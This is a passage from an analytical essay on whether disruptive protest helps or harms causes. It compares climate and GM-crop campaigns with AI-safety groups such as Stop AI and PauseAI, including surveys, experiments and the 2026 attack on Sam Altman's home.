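One reader of the forum post doubted the awareness figures. The share of people who said they had heard of Just Stop Oil rose from 87% before the blockades to 92% afterwards, but people often overstate their knowledge in surveys, so the study might have measured a wish to seem well informed about the environment. James Özden agreed that 92% was too high. About 60% of respondents also said they had heard of an organisation the researchers had made up.

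He was less worried about the main result, because the survey had described both groups in a sentence, so respondents knew which was more disruptive. That answers the concern that people didn't know what Just Stop Oil was, but only part of the concern about exaggeration. If someone exaggerated by the same amount in both surveys, the effect would cancel out when researchers compared their answers, but not if they became keener to look informed after taking the first survey. The reader also asked about people who first heard of Just Stop Oil during the blockades, who would have provided a cleaner test, but the Lab had not analysed them separately.

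The post acknowledged that the survey may have heightened the contrast between the two groups by describing them side by side, much as the American experiments did. A driver held up by a protest on the M25 is not reminded of Friends of the Earth in this way.

Other readers pointed to signs of polarisation. Among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, those more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policy less, while the opposite held among people who identified with it strongly. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared different people (p < 0.001), but not when they compared changes in the same people (p = 0.14), and the second comparison is better evidence of cause. A reader with a background in economics objected to calling the first result an "effect". Özden replied that the Lab was not claiming causation and that some context had been lost when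 he shortened the report.

Another reader concluded that radical tactics might help force action on popular causes but hurt unpopular ones, such as animal rights. Özden partly agreed, but he thought that on many neglected issues most people have no existing opinion to harden, and that a protest makes them form one. He conceded that there was little good evidence on how many would then support or oppose the cause.

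### Net zero and Insulate Britain

Defenders of disruption also cite cases in which governments acted after a protest. In June 2019, two months after Extinction Rebellion (XR) occupied central London, Britain adopted a legal target of net zero by 2050. They argue that 2050, which might once have looked ambitious, seemed moderate next to XR's demand for 2025.

The timing fits, but the government had asked its climate advisers about a net-zero date in October 2018, shortly before XR's public launch, and they recommended 2050 in May 2019. The argument also assumes that a radical demand makes a milder one look reasonable, but radical demands had little effect in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues. Participants rated groups rather than target dates, so the experiments do not refute the argument, but they give it little support.

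Insulate Britain raises a similar problem. In autumn 2021 its members repeatedly blocked the M25 and other roads to demand that the government insulate the country's homes. They were very unpopular, yet a year later the government promised £6 billion of new money for energy efficiency from 2025. By then, Russia had invaded Ukraine, gas prices had risen sharply and the Treasury had begun subsidising household heating bills, which gave ministers a strong reason to want better-insulated homes regardless of the protests.

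A climate activist from Singapore gave a third example in reply to the forum post. In early 2020 the country had no firm date for net zero and a carbon tax of $5. The activist then staged a protest that was radical by local standards, and the government later adopted a 2050 target and an $80 tax. But many other governments also tightened their targets in those years. Cases like these show that disruption doesn't always prevent a concession, but they don't show that it caused one. People are also more likely to remember blockades that were followed by a new policy than those that weren't.

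### When opponents of AI turn to violence

In a 2025 review summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, Chamberlain and Madsen found that a radical flank can help or harm moderate groups, and they thought harm more likely when violence is involved. Hendrik Meyer, a communication researcher at Hamburg, suggests that blocking cars may cross a similar moral line in Germany, so roadblocks could harm moderates there too.

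Experiments have not shown the harm clearly. In *The Radical Flank* (2024), Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had 485 people in Britain read about two invented student groups campaigning for greener catering. When one group harassed passers-by and injured a security guard, the peaceful group gained support. In a second experiment, with 455 people and an American anti-fracking movement, the main result was that the violent group lost support. But Dasch and colleagues cite research on real events, including a riot in Barcelona that reduced support for the anti-austerity movement and acts of environmental sabotage that reduced the Green Party's vote nearby. Readers of the invented articles were told which group had done what, which people may never learn after a real attack.

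AI campaigners faced this problem in November 2025. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, allegedly assaulted another member who had refused him access to the group's money, and made statements renouncing nonviolence. On 21 November OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after receiving a report that he wanted to harm employees. According to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the company also told them to remove their badges when leaving. Stop AI said it had expelled Kirchner and warned the police and AI companies. PauseAI US condemned the threat and pointed out that Kirchner had helped found Stop AI because PauseAI would not let him take illegal action.

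Some commentators blamed ideas that the two groups share. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* connected the threat to "AI Doomerism" in general, a label that covers both PauseAI's and Stop AI's warnings of extinction.

On 10 April 2026, at about 3:40 in the morning, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and security staff put out the fire, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn it down. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that he was charged with attempted murder. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing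 Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, nonetheless described both groups in *Fortune* as "facing questions". Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting there when told that it would. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but ended up answering reporters' questions about the attack. She said the group was being "really smeared".

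Goldman quoted outside observers on both sides. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and long-standing critic of the two groups, argued that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating violent extremists with people who want regulation or a pause.

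The attack put a peaceful group, PauseAI, under suspicion, as premise 3 predicts, but Stop AI's blockades were not the reason. Reporters connected the suspect to PauseAI through its own chat server, and they could have done so even if Stop AI had never blockaded anything. Kirchner's case gives critics of disruption a better argument, because he had co-founded Stop AI, a group committed to breaking the law. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues instead that organised nonviolence matters more after an attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". One alleged threat by a former member is too little evidence to show whether groups like hers restrain more people than they radicalise.

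Press coverage continued to place peaceful protest next to violence. In July, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a syndicated *Wall Street Journal* report, described a rise in violent threats against AI companies. The same day, the headline of *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ* (Dellinger, 2026) combined executives' fear for their lives with a peaceful display about OpenAI's military work. The article explained that the bags were a protest, not a threat, but people who saw only the headline would have missed that. In September, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that AI companies' interest in their opponents now extended to monitoring them.

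There is much less evidence on how politicians reacted. Goldman does not mention any member of Congress cancelling a meeting with Elmore's group. In Britain, PauseAI's sign-ups surged that September, five months after the attack. This suggests that any damage to its recruitment there was not severe, though the alarming news that drove the surge could have hidden a smaller loss.

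## Does the climate evidence apply to AI?

Most research on disruptive protest concerns climate change and animal rights. Premise 4 is that AI protest is similar enough to have the same effects. Defenders of disruption need a version of this premise too, because the M25 study can reassure Stop AI only if a result about Just Stop Oil also applies to protests at a company's front door in San Francisco.

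No published experiment appears to have shown people a blockade of an AI company and measured their opinions afterwards. Social Change Lab wrote in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. The two sides therefore argue about whether AI differs from climate change in ways that change how risky disruption is.

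### Awareness and public support

In 2023 Social Change Lab and a survey company asked 120 academics, mainly in sociology and political science, how effective disruptive protest might be for different kinds of issue, with "effective" defined as bringing about positive outcomes overall. The Lab reports that 69% thought disruption could be effective for issues that most people know about and support, such as climate change. For little-known issues with low support, such as farmed-animal advocacy, 48% called it effective and 42% ineffective. Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) reports that only 30% thought it effective for well-known but unpopular causes, such as opposition to vaccination.

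The academics also considered issues with low awareness but high support, such as traffic safety. Those who explained their answers disagreed sharply about how effective disruption is for such issues. Regina Werum of the University of Nebraska-Lincoln thought it highly effective, Winnifred Louis of the University of Queensland thought it highly ineffective, and Pamela Oliver of the University of Wisconsin had trouble imagining an issue of this kind.

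They also disagreed about the reasons. Colin Davis of the University of Bristol argued that protest helps when people already agree with a cause, because it gets them talking about it, but that a cause people know and reject gains nothing from being discussed. Colin Beck of Pomona College thought almost the opposite, that disruption may backfire when the public is already sympathetic and helps most when the public is unaware.

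Critics can also quote this survey, because 45% of the academics agreed that disruptive climate protests backfire. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% must have thought both that disruption could be effective and that it backfires. Social Change Lab suspects that they had different tactics in mind. That is plausible, since one respondent complained that "disruptive" could mean anything from blocking traffic to arson.

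The survey is best read as the informed opinion of one network of scholars, some of them sympathetic to protest, rather than a cross-section of the field. The Lab listed about 100 academics whose papers it rated highly or who edited leading journals. Just over half replied, and the Lab asked them to pass the survey on to two or three others, so more than half of the 120 respondents probably came through referrals. One respondent, Ben Kenward, had taken part in Extinction Rebellion's protests. The Lab's recent funders include Climate Emergency Fund, which finances disruptive groups.

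If their opinion is right, a lot depends on how aware people are of AI and how much they support regulating it. Most people in Britain have clearly heard of it. In a June 2026 poll of 2,055 adults, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* found that 42% deliberately limit their use of it. According to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, 57% expect it to cause widespread unemployment. *UK Compass*, which surveyed 2,774 adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation. In the United States, 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security in an October 2025 Gallup poll, even if the rules slowed development, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A campaign to regulate AI now looks like climate change in the academics' scheme, with high awareness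 and high support.

However, Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, which people who want a stronger regulator may not support. It has cited a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. One of its organisers doubted that most Americans felt strongly about it yet, since answering a poll question commits nobody to anything. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also cites surveys by the Seismic Foundation in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The ban may therefore be much less popular than regulation, as Just Stop Oil's ban on new oil licences was at times less popular than climate policy in general.

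### Extinction as a message

*AI Is on the March* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), a Social Change Lab report, described the AI safety movement as small, concentrated in richer countries, and divided between campaigners against present harms and campaigners against extinction. The report called most advocacy "insider-focused", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), the Lab contrasted the AI safety movement with the climate movement, which had turned scattered concerns into a global call for action. People in Britain who began thinking about the climate because of a roadblock in 2022 had dozens of established groups to join, while a blockade of an AI company draws attention to a movement with far fewer groups for new supporters.

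The Lab then tested which AI harms make people want to act. In March 2026 it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the results on an index where environmental harms scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The scores appear to be relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

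The trial tested messages about AI harms, not protest tactics, so its results don't show how people would react to a blockade. A message can also fail to recruit people without putting them off. The same post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Stories about existential risk made readers more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. The trial is therefore a reason for blockaders to change their message, but it is not evidence of backfire.

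The post's author sees the same pattern in what people do. PauseAI's London protest in February 2026 drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition is much easier than marching, and by November PauseAI could bring out around 1,000 people.

### First impressions and expert support

On LessWrong, a forum where people worried about AI risk debate strategy, one critic thought that even PauseAI's small, lawful rallies were premature. The critic argued that most people had never heard that AI could cause extinction, so their first contact with the idea would be "those crazy fringe protestors", and anyone who tried to persuade them later would have to overcome that impression. AI companies could make it worse by encouraging newspapers to associate the protesters with vandals. If the critic is right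 about lawful rallies, the objection should apply more strongly to disruptive protests, such as chaining doors.

A PauseAI organiser called the idea of a backfire baseless, though she granted that there was no great dataset on it. Another campaigner said that nobody likes being handed flyers, but that passers-by become interested once they hear PauseAI's are about AI, and that the initial hostility comes from people who think the campaigners support AI. Between a quarter and a half are open to the extinction argument or already know it. Most of the others don't argue, but pay more attention to unemployment, deepfakes or military uses, which fits the Lab's trial. The critic welcomed this as the kind of information they had been asking for.

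This evidence still comes from conversations with people who chose to stop. A commuter may like a campaigner who offers a leaflet but not the same campaigner sitting in front of a locked door. The critics had even less evidence. In another discussion, someone claimed that the public had come to see activists as harmful and, when asked for evidence, answered that it was "entirely vibes". A British PauseAI protester replied that people more often thought the group naive or suspected it of working for Elon Musk. The protester also said that they deliberately borrowed XR's look to make it obvious what they were doing and to get better pictures. This makes it easier for the public to connect PauseAI with XR, even though PauseAI forbids XR's lawbreaking.

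Climate and animal-rights research helps a little here. XR became far better known during the April 2019 occupation and environmental concern did not fall, but respondents had known about climate change for years. Animal advocacy is a less familiar cause, and the temporary backlash after the Grand National protest fits the critics' fear. But their argument has been weaker since 2026, when news of AI agents hacking companies reached many people who had never seen a protest.

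The reader who objected to Stop AI's 99% figure raised a related worry about credibility, pointing out that climate protesters have a large body of scientific work behind them. Another reader answered that climate science gives little support to a substantial risk of human extinction, and that XR and Just Stop Oil had talked about extinction anyway. A third doubted that XR meant human extinction, since its name refers to the mass extinction of species. The second reader replied by citing XR's introductory video and said that, in any case, disagreeing with experts doesn't seem to stop a protest group from succeeding.

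That reply shows that a group can grow while overstating its case, but not that overstatement is harmless. Most of XR's audience already accepted that the climate was warming and that this was dangerous, an advantage Stop AI lacks. Stop AI's own release gave AI experts' estimate of the extinction risk as 14% to 30%, and an organiser warned that the survey behind the higher figure had a self-selection problem. Either figure would alarm most readers, so the group gained little by claiming 99% and gave its opponents an easy point to attack. However, AI protesters can point to researchers who work on the technology and have joined their demonstrations.

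### Policymakers and AI company staff

Many critics care less about the general public than about a few thousand people in government and at AI companies. Anton Leicht makes the fullest case of this kind in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, which he wrote shortly before the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. He opposes building any popular movement for AI safety, including a lawful one.

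One of his reasons is that movements are bad at changing their demands. Useful AI policy changes with the technology, and a movement built in 2023 to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would now be asking for something unworkable. Road-safety campaigners can point to falling deaths to show supporters that a new demand serves the old purpose, but AI campaigners can't. He expects people who joined out of anger about jobs, inequality or technology companies to take over the movement. Stop AI would have less need to change its demand, because a ban on superintelligence doesn't depend on the details of any one model.

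He also fears that a manufactured movement would discredit real public concern. He argues that 99 US senators voted to strike down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was genuine. If AI safety donors had been visibly organising that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturfing, a paid campaign posing as a grassroots one. Public concern has not yet been discredited in this way, although PauseAI did campaign against the moratorium. Leicht thinks PauseAI escaped notice only because the populist Steve Bannon's campaign was so much larger. Since then, more than 800 community groups in 49 states have organised against data centres, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, and it would be hard to present them all as the work of a few donors.

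Leicht accepts that a radical flank can help moderate groups if people see the two as clearly distinct. He doubts people will make that distinction in AI safety, where radicals and moderates may share funders and few outsiders know the field. This is his strongest point, because Simpson and colleagues kept their two groups apart, whereas journalists linked PauseAI to the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home.

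PauseAI's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, take the other side. They argue that a civic movement could make efforts to regulate AI much more likely to succeed and that funders have badly neglected it, though their post also asks for money. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* concedes that insiders once had good reason to keep quiet, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, but argues against leaving everything to a small elite. The British protester on LessWrong had heard that politicians ask lobbyists where the protests are if the issue is so important. If that is common, a lack of protests also hurts lobbyists, though a lawful march would fix that as well as a blockade would.

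One writer on LessWrong argued that people who seek modest changes inside AI companies have to understand how each company works, while radicals often think of the companies as "faceless bogeymen". A PauseAI volunteer who had given up a career in machine learning disagreed, saying that a recent campaign was about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and that the organisers had thought about how its staff would feel. But the volunteer admitted struggling to have real two-way conversations with people at the leading companies. This is one person's experience, but the volunteer defends protest and belongs to a group that doesn't block doors.

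The hunger strikes of September 2025 led to a similar argument. A critic said they were more likely to marginalise the strikers' views than to spread them, because a hunger strike shows how strongly someone believes something but not why it is true. A man on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office answered that he was making a modest demand, that the company say publicly it would halt frontier development if all the other major companies did. He had also given three interviews in 24 hours. Another reader reported that he had spoken with two sympathetic DeepMind employees. The critic doubted that this had changed anyone's mind, since some DeepMind staff were already extremely worried about extinction. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the strike drove staff away, but the striker was sitting on the pavement and did not stop them from getting to work.

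By November 2026 some supporters were complaining instead that protest was too gentle. *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued this about the demonstration held on the day Anthropic went public. Some signs contained inside jokes, and one told the company, "You said you wouldn't push the frontier." A speaker shouted "shut it down!", then took the microphone back to explain that he meant recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli thought the event would look like a family squabble to a reporter, and that people who seem to be teasing their friends do not convey an emergency.

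Tadepalli considered the objection that harsher protest would alienate sympathetic employees and predicted that "they will understand". His evidence was the 2022 strike of graduate students at the University of California, which he helped to organise. Many students liked their supervisors and feared damaging the relationship, but the professors he talked to understood that the strike was not personal. The comparison is limited because the students wanted their university to treat them better, while the protesters want Anthropic's engineers to stop doing their jobs. Tadepalli also wrote that he didn't know "the full game board".

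He also quoted a report that some Anthropic staff had begun to ask whether the company should stop training better models, and that Dario Amodei had urged them not to listen to outside activists. This suggests that at least some staff had not dismissed the activists. It doesn't show that protest raised the question, because employees also read, and often wrote, the alarming research on AI.

### Blocking an office instead of a road

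Stop AI usually blocks the offices of a company it accuses of endangering people, whereas Just Stop Oil held up ordinary drivers. The surveyed academics would mostly approve of Stop AI's choice of target, because they thought protests were more likely to do good when aimed at institutions that cause the harm, such as governments and fossil-fuel companies. Apollo Academic Surveys reports that 90% considered non-violent climate protests aimed at the government at least somewhat effective, but that question covered lawful marches as well as disruption.

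Experiments give this some support. *Webinar*, an announcement for an online event on protest research, summarises work by Kylie Fuller and Robb Willer on how clearly an action connects to its cause. Disruptive actions with a weak connection reduced support for the group, although they often brought more media coverage and donations. Putting a chain on OpenAI's door connects to AI much more clearly than throwing soup on a painting connects to oil.

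Other results are less encouraging for Stop AI. The choice of target made no difference in Jarren Nylund's British study, and an office occupation was among the actions that reduced support for climate policy in the French experiment. An office blockade also inconveniences the company's employees, so it may annoy the public less than a roadblock but annoy the people whom Leicht and others least want to lose.

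### Genetically modified crops as a rival comparison

Genetically modified (GM) crops may be a better comparison for AI than climate change. Like AI, they were a new and profitable technology backed by powerful companies, and had caused no obvious disaster. One researcher, who had joined several AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours studying the European campaign against GM crops and consulted six historians. Campaigners blocked ships and destroyed crops in test fields. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. From 1999, Europe effectively stopped approving new GM crops for several years.

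Disruption, and even the destruction of property, did not prevent the campaign against GM food from winning. Some of it worked without persuading anyone. Activists often wrecked crops in secret to make trials more expensive, and extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. But public opinion turned against GM food during the mad cow disease crisis and the excitement over Dolly the cloned sheep, and the campaigners also had supermarkets willing to drop GM food and Green parties in several governments. We cannot tell from this history how much the blockades contributed.

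The researcher advised against sabotaging chip supplies and was unsure about disruption. Blocking the entrance to an AI company might, like blocking a ship, cause little public anger. But GM campaigners had no friends inside Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, while many AI safety researchers work at the companies that Stop AI blockades. AI companies were also less vulnerable to a boycott because they were not building models for short-term profit.

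Some of the comparison has become outdated since 2023. The researcher thought then that AI companies probably lobbied less than biotechnology companies had when they spent over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* now reports 3,570 registered federal AI lobbyists and a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The researcher also thought that AI protesters' greatest weakness was a lack of political allies. Since then, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI has persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures by talking to them about extinction, without disruptive protest.
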